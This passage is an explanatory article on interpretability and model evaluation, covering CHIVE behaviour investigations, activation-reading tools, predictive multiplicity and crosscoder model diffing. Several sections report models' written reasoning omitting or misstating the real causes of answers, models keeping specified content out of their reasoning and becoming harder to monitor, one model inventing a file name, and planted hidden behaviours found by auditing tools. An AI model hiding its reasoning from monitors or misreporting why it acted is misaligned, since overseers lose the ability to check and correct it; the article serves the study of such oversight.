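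To find such cases automatically, CHIVE first samples 30 responses from the target model to each of thousands of prompts, most of which come from real conversations with chatbots. A screening model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, then searches the responses for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 percent of the time. For each case it writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, such as whether the response treats max as the top of the range. The question then stays fixed, and a separate model applies it to every response, so the investigating agent can't redefine the behaviour to suit a theory.

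During the investigation, the agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on the prompt, trying to support its own explanation and refute rival ones. A judge model then scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation, and CHIVE discards weakly supported cases. A thorough investigation cost about $1.90 in Opus fees and a lighter one about $0.90, not counting the cost of running the target model.

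Some of the causes would have been hard to guess. One model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the wording was changed to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Another model invented a file name because its standing instructions required it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing.

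Experiments like these show which words matter, but not why training made the model sensitive to them. They also work poorly on rare behaviour, which takes many more responses to measure. Unstable behaviour is difficult for them too, such as when a story's protagonist changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording of the prompt.

### Judging an explanation by its predictions

The true cause of a model's behaviour is usually unknown, so explanations cannot be checked against it. Karvonen and colleagues instead use counterfactual simulatability, a standard that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023. It judges an explanation by how well it helps an observer predict what the model will do when someone edits the input. For example, "The parameter names misled Gemma" is a better explanation than "Gemma is bad at arithmetic" because it correctly predicts that renaming the parameters will remove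 the error, while the other predicts that the error will remain.

To test interpretation tools, the researchers turned CHIVE's experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had moved it by at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims were plausible, since the investigating agent had thought each edit worth trying. After filtering out vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once and results that did not reproduce, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

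A second agent, the predictor, read the prompt and the response and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition it had no other information. In the other conditions it could call one of three tools up to five times. If a tool's output explains the behaviour, the predictions should improve.

### Three tools that read activations

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers also use to untangle neurons, write the activations at one point in a text, h, as a weighted sum of features from a dictionary:

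h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is one feature's fixed pattern of activations, and each f is that feature's strength on the current token. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. A language model then labels each feature from the texts that activate it most. In the CHIVE test, the predictor chose up to 32 tokens per call and received the labels of the 15 strongest features for each token. The dictionary is fixed after training, so a concept without its own feature may not appear in the output.

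An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English. For example, the predictor could select the passage where Gemma states the range and ask the oracle what the range is based on. Researchers have to train an oracle on questions whose answers they already know, such as what the original text was about, so its accuracy on other kinds of questions depends on how well that training generalizes.

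Natural-language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, don't need known answers. They consist of two models, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser writes a short text z about the activations h, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from the text alone. Training reduces the average squared error of the reconstruction, R(z):

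L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The usual score is 1 − L/V, where L is the autoencoder's error and V is the error from always guessing the average activations. An autoencoder that does no better than that guess scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The trained autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Nothing in this formula requires the text to be readable or true. The text is readable largely because both models are first trained on text summaries written by Claude, but it may still be false. For example, the output for a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and give less weight to details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different training signal that limits the growth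 of such invented details.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the more basic objection that a text can contain enough information to identify a set of activations and still be wrong about what they do. Suppose one description of Gemma's activations mentions a function's range and the names max and min, and another adds that the names are causing a mistake. If the reconstructor recovers the activations equally well from both, training does not reward the addition, even though it is the only part that explains the error.

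### What the tools added to reading the transcript

None of the three tools improved the predictions. The table gives AUROC on the claims about Gemma, with predictors from three companies.

| Information available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt and response only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
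| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The tools did not help on Qwen3-8B either, where Karvonen and colleagues used only Opus 4.8 as the predictor. Allowing more calls or more tokens per call made no measurable difference, and neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 searched for better prompts and settings for each tool.

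The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, mostly to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy therefore fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones.

Karvonen and colleagues explain that the natural-language autoencoder's outputs usually mention both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connect them. They had a judge model search the outputs for an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour, and it found one for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6 percent). Vaguer hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the transcript.

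A true description can mislead if it omits the causal link. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch tend to set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. These descriptions led the predictor to lower its probability that changing the default would change the channel Gemma looked up, from 0.56 to 0.32, even though changing the default would have done so.

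Better interpretability tools may not reveal why a model gave a particular answer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a mark beside one option. The mark was beside the correct answer in the first 30 questions and beside a wrong answer in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge model tried to tell from the autoencoder's output whether the mark had caused the error. Changes to the autoencoder's design that improved most other scores did not improve the score on this test. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

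### How far the negative result reaches

The result hardly matters in practice for a developer who has an odd answer and an obvious way to edit the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that running the edit takes little effort and answers the question directly. They regard the test as a proxy for questions that no edit can settle cleanly, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised that it was being tested. Failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for the harder ones, but the evidence is indirect because a prompt edit could isolate the cause of every behaviour in the dataset.

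The test also let the predictors read activations but not change them. Editing the prompt would have given them the answer, and changing activations would have come close to that. The rule made the test fair but excluded some of the methods best suited to finding causes. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) presents one such method, which trains a small module to change the activations so that the model responds as if someone had edited the prompt, then cancels individual changes to see which ones produce the effect. Karvonen and colleagues' result therefore provides little evidence about interventions of this kind, or about methods that trace a computation through the weights.

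The three tools had done well in earlier tests, such as AuditBench, in which researchers used extra training to plant a hidden behaviour. A planted behaviour tends to appear in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt, so an agent can look for concepts that seem out of place. In the randomNum case, however, the cause was in the prompt.

Another defence of these tools is that they suggest explanations that a developer can test by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. A natural-language autoencoder's output suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. Editing the prompt alone would not have located that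 data.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary even in this case. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models without revealing the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. Opus 4.1 named the faulty data first in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 named it first in three of ten, and among its first three guesses in six. Neither model could have known the published answer, but the people who wrote the description knew it, which may have made the cause easier to guess.

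### The model's own reasons

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, gives the developer an explanation without extra work. It is most informative when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing down intermediate steps, because the text then has to contain some of the work. If the model could have answered without it, the text may omit whatever decided the answer.

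*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI, found that longer reasoning usually makes it easier for a reader to detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as misconduct. OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, adds that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs. But reasoning that is good enough for detecting misconduct may not be good enough for finding the cause of an answer.

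Karvonen and colleagues also ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning switched on. A predictor with access to the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 in the tests without it. The reasoning probably helped, although the two scores come from different sets of behaviours.

A model's written reasoning is sometimes misleading. In one test, a model had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning gave the programme's popularity as the explanation. But the programme was first in the list, and when it was moved to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. In another case, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and the model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, the reasoning contained nothing about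 how to portray Wilson. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the model wrote the peace-seeking version in only 3 responses. Written reasoning is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but a developer should test any that matter by editing the prompt.

The reasons a model gives after answering are less reliable. In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues added the user's opinion to posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly. When the opinion changed a model's verdict, they asked the model why it had given that answer. Qwen3-8B cited the opinion 1 percent of the time, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B never did.

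### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

As models improve, they can solve harder problems without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no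 figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

The cause seems to be the ordinary work of improving models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models reason better without writing when initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect proxies, but expect written reasoning to become a less useful guide as models grow more capable. OpenAI has already reported a decline for Astra, whose system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, states that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of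 earlier models.

Developers may be able to counteract some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. This made the reasoning more revealing in three models where it had become less so, and also in models without that problem. But reasoning can be informative about an output without naming its cause. For example, "I'll choose *Phineas and Ferb* because it was a big hit" predicts the choice but doesn't mention what caused it, which was the order of the list.

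### Training a model on experiments about itself

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data, because each one records how an edit affected a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on about 37,000 and 40,000 claims about their own responses. After each response, the model had to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had run the experiments on Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3.5-397B had run them on itself, so Qwen3.5-397B's improvement can't have come from copying a stronger model.

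Both models became much better at predicting their own behaviour on new cases, including simulated conversations of a kind not in the training data. Their AUROC was within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's, which read the same transcripts without special training. They also became better at predicting whether they would have answered differently without a cue in the prompt, a type of question they were not trained on. The table gives approximate accuracies, calculated from the published error rates. Guessing would score 50 percent.

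| Type of cue | Model | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's opinion of a person's conduct | Qwen3-8B | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| User's opinion of a person's conduct | Qwen3.5-397B | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Hint in a multiple-choice question | Qwen3-8B | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Hint in a multiple-choice question | Qwen3.5-397B | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Qwen3.5-397B's scores understate what it learned, because it still answered "no" too often even when it ranked the cases well.

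A developer would gain more from a model that could identify the cause of its answer without being given an edit to consider, since anyone who already has an edit in mind can run it. Training models to write full explanations had mixed results. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models' predictions less accurate, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong.

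The yes/no training probably did not teach the models to inspect their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on experiments about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other model predicted its own.

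## Choosing between models that score equally well

Before releasing a model, developers usually have to choose between several candidates, such as versions trained with different settings, or an old model and its proposed replacement. They mostly choose by accuracy on held-out data, but the leading candidates often score practically the same. How much the choice matters then depends on how much the candidates differ in ways the score does not measure.

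### How two accurate models can disagree about 2,000 people

Suppose a lender has two models that predict whether applicants will repay, and each is correct for 90 percent of 10,000 applicants and wrong for the other 1,000. Because there are only two possible answers, the models disagree about an applicant exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. They could therefore disagree about anywhere from no applicants, if they make the same 1,000 mistakes, to 2,000 applicants, or 20 percent, if they have no mistakes in common. In the latter case, the prediction for those 2,000 people depends on which model the lender uses, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

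More candidates can make this worse. Imagine ten such models, no two of which share a mistake. Every applicant then gets the wrong answer from exactly one model and the right answer from the other nine. Any two of the models still agree about 80 percent of the applicants, but there is no applicant about whom all ten agree. (A majority vote would be right every time in this extreme case, which helps to explain why developers often combine several models.)

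Researchers measure both effects. Discrepancy, 20 percent here, is the largest share of answers that would change if the lender switched to one of the other models. Ambiguity, 100 percent here, is the share of people who would get a different answer from at least one of the other models. Hsu and Calmon (2022) point out in *Rashomon Capacity* that such counts can exaggerate the conflict. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly identical, but they count as a disagreement when the cut-off is 0.5.

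The models under comparison belong to what researchers call a Rashomon set. It contains every model h of a given kind whose loss L(h) is within a small tolerance ε of the best model's:

Rashomon set = {h : L(h) ≤ L(best) + ε}

The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001 after a Japanese film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. He had retrained a small neural network 100 times from different random starts and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Predictive multiplicity occurs when such models give conflicting predictions for the same person, and ambiguity is the share of people affected. Analysts choose a tolerance, which is how much worse than the best model a model can score and still be included. A larger tolerance admits more models and therefore more conflict, so a figure for ambiguity means little unless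 the tolerance is also given.

### Fifty networks that differ only in their random start

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar held-out performance. This does harm when the models behave differently on other data. A sound model may score just as well as an unsound one, and arbitrary details of training determine which of them the developer gets. The hospital tags on X-rays were a different problem, because the tag predicted the label better than the lungs did, so training would favour the tag every time.

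D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a simple epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts, however many, determine only that difference. If infections grow at 0.2 per day, a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. But about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 4.5 percent with the second. In their simulation, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started. Medical knowledge of how long patients stay infectious, which the case counts can't provide, would show which pair is right.

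D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which use chosen inputs to test a particular requirement, such as coping with poor image quality. The table gives the results in percent, with the standard deviation across the 50 networks in percentage points.

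| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary held-out images (ImageNet) | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9 | 0.2 |

The networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. The correlations between accuracy on ordinary images and results on corrupted images were weak and compatible with zero. A developer who needed a network for low-resolution cameras and picked the one with the best held-out score would therefore have been choosing more or less at random. A larger, more accurate model reduced the variation on pixelated images to 0.8 points but had more variation, 1.9 points, on images with altered contrast.

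Any two of the ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16 percent of the ordinary images and 51 percent of the ObjectNet images. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because the networks got three-quarters of the ObjectNet images wrong, and with many possible answers, two wrong ones can also differ.

The medical case is closer to a decision that a hospital might face. D'Amour and colleagues took a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, and made ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. AUROC varied more between versions on 287 photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the 3,712 photographs of the standard test. The smaller sample probably does not account for this (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Calibration could also differ between versions. A model is well calibrated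 if, for example, about 70 percent of the patients with a predicted risk of 70 percent have the disease. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the new one. Ten versions and 287 photographs are limited evidence, but a clinic that uses the new camera type would want to know which version it was getting.

Stress tests need only black-box access, and they exposed these differences without anyone explaining how a network worked. But as with shortcuts, somebody has to think of a requirement before they can test for it.

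In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained language models to rate the similarity of sentences. They then measured how closely the models' ratings of sentences about "a man", "a woman" and various professions followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 among models with nearly the same accuracy. Checking one model for a shortcut therefore does not show whether the next run of the same code will produce a model that uses it, so developers have to check every version they ship.

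Averaging the candidates is a common response. D'Amour's later comment, *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), accepts that averaging makes predictions more stable and often more accurate, but reports that the average can do worse than the best candidate when the candidates vary greatly on a stress test. D'Amour prefers stating requirements precisely, using knowledge of the subject and collecting better data. These all add information that the original training data lacked, as the doctors' knowledge does in the epidemic.

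### Conflicting predictions about real people

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied how often equally good models conflict in practice, which worst-case arithmetic does not show. They used data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that a released inmate will return to prison for a new crime. The data covered about 17,500 releases, 39 percent of which ended in such a return. They then searched for accurate models of a very simple kind, which add up whole-number points for each feature and compare the total with a threshold.

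Researchers have found that many similarly accurate models can exist without severe predictive multiplicity. Models that weigh the features differently can still agree about individual inmates much more often than in the theoretical worst case. This is reassuring, but when models disagree about an inmate, the prediction still depends on which model the prison service uses.

All of these models were readable, so predictive multiplicity is a separate problem from opacity, and interpretation does not solve it. An inmate could see exactly which points produced a high-risk classification under one model and a low-risk one under another, and still have no reason to regard either as correct.

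Singh and Castillo recommend giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. The outcome then doesn't depend on which model is chosen, and inmates get the benefit of the doubt. But someone counts as a likely reoffender only if every model agrees, so the policy misses at least as many reoffenders as any single model does. Courts and the prison service should decide whether that is acceptable, since it can't be determined from accuracy figures.

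Another approach is to edit the models until they agree. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, start with 25 good models and repeatedly pick a pair that disagrees strongly. They take the cases where one model's predictions are higher than the other's, find which model fits the known outcomes worse in those cases, and shift its predictions towards both those outcomes and the average of the whole set. They keep the change only if it reduces the error. This cut the rate of disagreement by more than 99 percent on two widely used datasets, one for predicting income and one for predicting reoffending, and changed accuracy by less than 1 percent.

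Much of that agreement follows from the method, which repeatedly moves the models towards a common average. A better test is how closely the predictions match what happened to similar people, and that error fell by about 5 percent on the income data and 2 percent on the reoffending data. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, but these gains are small compared with the 99 percent drop in disagreement. A developer who started from a different pool of 25 models might also reach a different consensus.

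It may be better to report disagreement between the models than to remove it. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that if equally accurate models strongly disagree about a person, none of them can make a reliable prediction for that person, however accurate they are on average. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) extends this check by making small changes to the person's data and counting how often the models' predictions then differ from the original one. A lender could use either measure to find applications with unreliable predictions and send them to a loan officer. Neither measure can reveal a mistake that all the models share.

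### Why many good models make a readable one likely

If many models are equally good, the developer might as well choose one that people can read. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes this case for decisions about loans, bail and health care. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that developers should use interpretable models for such decisions instead of relying on explanations of opaque ones.

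Their main example is a dataset from FICO, the US credit-scoring company, with 23 features for predicting whether a borrower will default. FICO released it for a competition to explain black-box models, and the organisers believed that no model could be both accurate and interpretable. Rudin and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
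| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model (interpretable) | 73.8% | 0.806 |

Accuracy varied by about two points from one test sample to another, so the order of the top few models means little. The interpretable model was about as accurate as the others. A single decision tree with only seven end points also reached about 72 percent.

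A geometric argument explains why this need not be luck. Each model is represented as a point, with models that make similar predictions close together. If every complex model lies within a distance δ of some simple one, then any ball of radius δ centred on a complex model contains at least one simple model. When the ball fits inside the Rashomon set, that simple model is also in the set, so it must be about as accurate as the others there. If 50 such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least 50 accurate simple models. If the set is too small for even one ball, it may contain none.

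The size of the Rashomon set is therefore crucial, and Rudin and colleagues argue that noise tends to make it large. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no application form records, such as a later illness. Such noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from sample to sample, so complex models are more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. A developer who notices this overfitting will turn to simpler models, a larger share of which are good.

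This reasoning applies to noisy tabular data, as Rudin and colleagues stress. It applies much less to images and text, where the input often determines the right answer almost completely, and it is doubtful that any model simple enough to read performs nearly as well as a good one.

Even for tabular data, developers cannot use the argument to identify the right model. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one FICO feature at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18 percent and that of logistic regression by 2 percent. Scrambling the share of revolving credit a borrower was using raised logistic regression's loss by 23 percent and did not change the additive model's. An accurate explanation of one good model is therefore a poor guide to what predicts default, because another good model may hardly use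 the same feature.

Rudin and colleagues treat this variety as an opportunity. For some simple kinds of model, software can now list every good one, and an expert can search the list for a model with other desirable properties, such as never lowering the predicted risk when a borrower misses more payments. The expert needs to be able to interpret the candidates to choose among them, and can then reject a model for a flaw that, in an opaque model, might be discovered only after release.

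### What a gap of 0.017 settles

More recent results suggest that readable models sometimes predict less well than black boxes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) compared four kinds of black box, including a small neural network, with simpler models on public tabular datasets. One of the simpler models, an additive spline model, fits a smooth curve to each feature and adds up the curves' values, so a person can see from each curve how the prediction changes with that feature. The average AUROC was 0.917 for the black boxes, 0.900 for the additive spline model and 0.883 for a linear model.

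AUROC is also the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the black boxes ordered 917 correctly and the additive model 900, so the black boxes made 17 percent fewer mistakes. How many loans or diagnoses that would change depends on the threshold the user sets, which AUROC does not depend on.

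The gap is larger than the variation between random splits of the data, which is good evidence that a model with one curve per feature loses some accuracy across these datasets as a whole. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the difference to interactions between features, like the one between recent loans and repayment records in the toy loan model. The result is evidence against the claim that readable models are never less accurate.

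This comparison does not refute Rudin's position, which concerns noisy problems. The datasets included spam emails, speech sounds and wine quality alongside medical records, so the average may combine no gap on some datasets with a large gap on others. Readable models can also do better than the additive spline model. A short decision tree can represent interactions, and a developer can add a named interaction to an additive model. However, 0.917 is the average for four black boxes, and a developer would ship the best of them, so the performance lost by choosing a readable model could be larger. Any advantage on held-out data might also shrink in a new hospital or a new year.

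Selbæk and Hammer also rebuilt predictions from explanations of the black boxes, by turning each explanation into one curve per feature and adding up the values. The best of these, from the attribution method SHAP, scored 0.895, about the same as the additive model fitted directly to the data. A developer who chooses a black box for its extra 0.017 and then explains it one feature at a time therefore leaves out the part of the model that justified the choice. Unless the explanation also covers interactions between features, the additive model would have served its readers about as well, and its curves describe it completely.

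A developer can measure the accuracy gap on a given dataset by fitting both a black box and a readable model, which takes little compute for tabular data. If the black box is no more accurate, there seems to be little reason to use it. If it is more accurate, the developer can look for the interactions between variables that explain the gap, then either add them to the readable model or decide whether the remaining gain in accuracy justifies using the black box.

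### Comparing two language models by their outputs

A developer choosing between language models can't pick a readable one instead, because nobody has a readable model that can hold a conversation. Benchmarks measure only what their designers thought to test. Model diffing means looking for systematic differences between two models without deciding beforehand what those differences might be. The name comes from "diff" tools, which show programmers which lines of code have changed.

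The simplest way to compare two models is to compare their outputs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Another language model listed the differences between each pair of responses, and software grouped similar differences into hypotheses such as "model A uses more tables". A judge model then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

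Kempf and colleagues used this method to compare two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. Direct counts confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2 to 11.1 percent. A more complex method, which ran the responses through a third model and used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features they activated, did about equally well, but its descriptions were more literal. For example, it described an increase in pipe and hyphen characters where the simpler method described tables that organise information.

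Both methods failed on a version of Google's Gemma that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. They found side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers, but not the assumption itself. The model never stated it in response to those prompts, so comparing outputs could not reveal it. A developer could try prompts more likely to reveal it, but would again have to suspect the assumption first. White-box access might help in such cases.

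### What a crosscoder learns

Comparing two models' activations is difficult because the numbers have no common meaning, even between copies of one network trained from different random starts. Models from different companies may not even have the same quantity of them. A crosscoder gets around this by learning one dictionary of features for both models. It extends the sparse autoencoder, which writes one model's activations as a weighted sum of features. Given the same text, let a be model A's activations and b be model B's:

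a ≈ f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ

b ≈ f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + fₙqₙ

A crosscoder gives each feature a single strength f, shared by both models, and two activation patterns, p in model A and q in model B. Training adjusts the patterns until, in each model, the sum of the patterns multiplied by their strengths is close to the real activations, with only a few features active at a time. A feature for French text, for example, would have one pattern in each model, and the crosscoder would match the two.

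To find features that belong mainly to one model, researchers compare the sizes of the two patterns:

share of model A = ‖p‖ / (‖p‖ + ‖q‖)

A value near 0.5 indicates a feature shared by both models, a value near 1 a feature exclusive to model A, and a value near 0 a feature exclusive to model B. But training favors shared features over exclusive ones, because only a few features can be active at once and a shared feature reduces the error for both models instead of just one.

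*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces a modified design, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, to remove this bias. It divides the dictionary into three parts before training: features for model A only, for model B only, and for both. In A's part, every q is fixed at zero, so those features cannot help to reconstruct B, and making them shared brings no benefit. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 features most biased towards Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average share of 0.89, so they still contributed to the other model.

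The study, from February, was the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken first compared Llama with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Among the features exclusive to Qwen, they found one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. They tested it by steering, which means adding a feature's pattern to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the pattern made it produce something like propaganda, and subtracting the pattern made it give a more truthful answer. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism, and steering with it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

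The second comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The OpenAI model had a feature that made it identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. With the copyright feature turned up, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. With it turned down, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted texts but mostly made them up. DeepSeek's model had a Communist Party feature like Qwen's. Because DeepSeek built this model on Qwen3-8B, as its name indicates, the match is weaker confirmation than one in an unrelated model would be.

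The copyright feature is the most valuable of these results because Jiralerspong and Bricken did not know about the mechanism in advance. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features, and a developer could have found those differences by asking both models about Tiananmen Square. Comparing outputs might also have revealed the copyright mechanism, because refusals are easy to see. They compared their method mainly with other crosscoders, so the study cannot show how much examining activations added to comparing outputs.

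### False alarms and simpler methods

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the new dedicated design with ordinary crosscoders on artificial data containing 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The dedicated design recovered more of the 102, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also generally had a higher rate of false positives. Some of these were shared concepts assigned to one model, and others were features that matched no concept.

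Real models have no list of true differences to check against, and Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the features identified as exclusive captured no meaningful difference in behaviour. Whether some of the useful ones appeared also depended on chance. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five of their training runs, which used different seeds and settings, while American exceptionalism appeared in four and narrower features on topics such as Taiwan in two or three.

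They argue that for safety work a missed difference is worse than a false alarm, which further tests can rule out. That is reasonable if the number of tests is manageable, but 5 percent of a dictionary of about 131,000 features is more than 6,000 candidates. Jiralerspong and Bricken reduced the number by having a language model label the features, then using steering to test only those whose labels seemed potentially concerning. The search for features does not depend on prior suspicion, but this selection partly does, because a feature with a harmless label would not have been tested.

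Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, which has had further training on a narrow topic, presents the opposite difficulty. The two models share nearly everything, and their differences are so small that crosscoders tend to ignore them. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (March 2026), Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues address this by also training the crosscoder to predict the difference b − a from the non-shared features alone. They tested it on ten models with planted behaviours, such as giving risky financial advice, hinting at a secret word or treating a false claim about baking cakes as true. It found a feature that controlled the behaviour in all ten models, while the best older crosscoder did so in six.

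Kassem and colleagues also ran a null test comparing two identical copies of Llama. Every non-shared feature had a share between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce false differences.

Their claim of zero false positives is less informative. In the comparison with older crosscoders, they counted a false positive whenever a method found no working feature for a model, which most people would call a miss. They tested the top three features for each model, and in most settings only the first systematically affected the behaviour. Many of the candidates were therefore false positives by the usual definition, though a developer can easily check three features per model.

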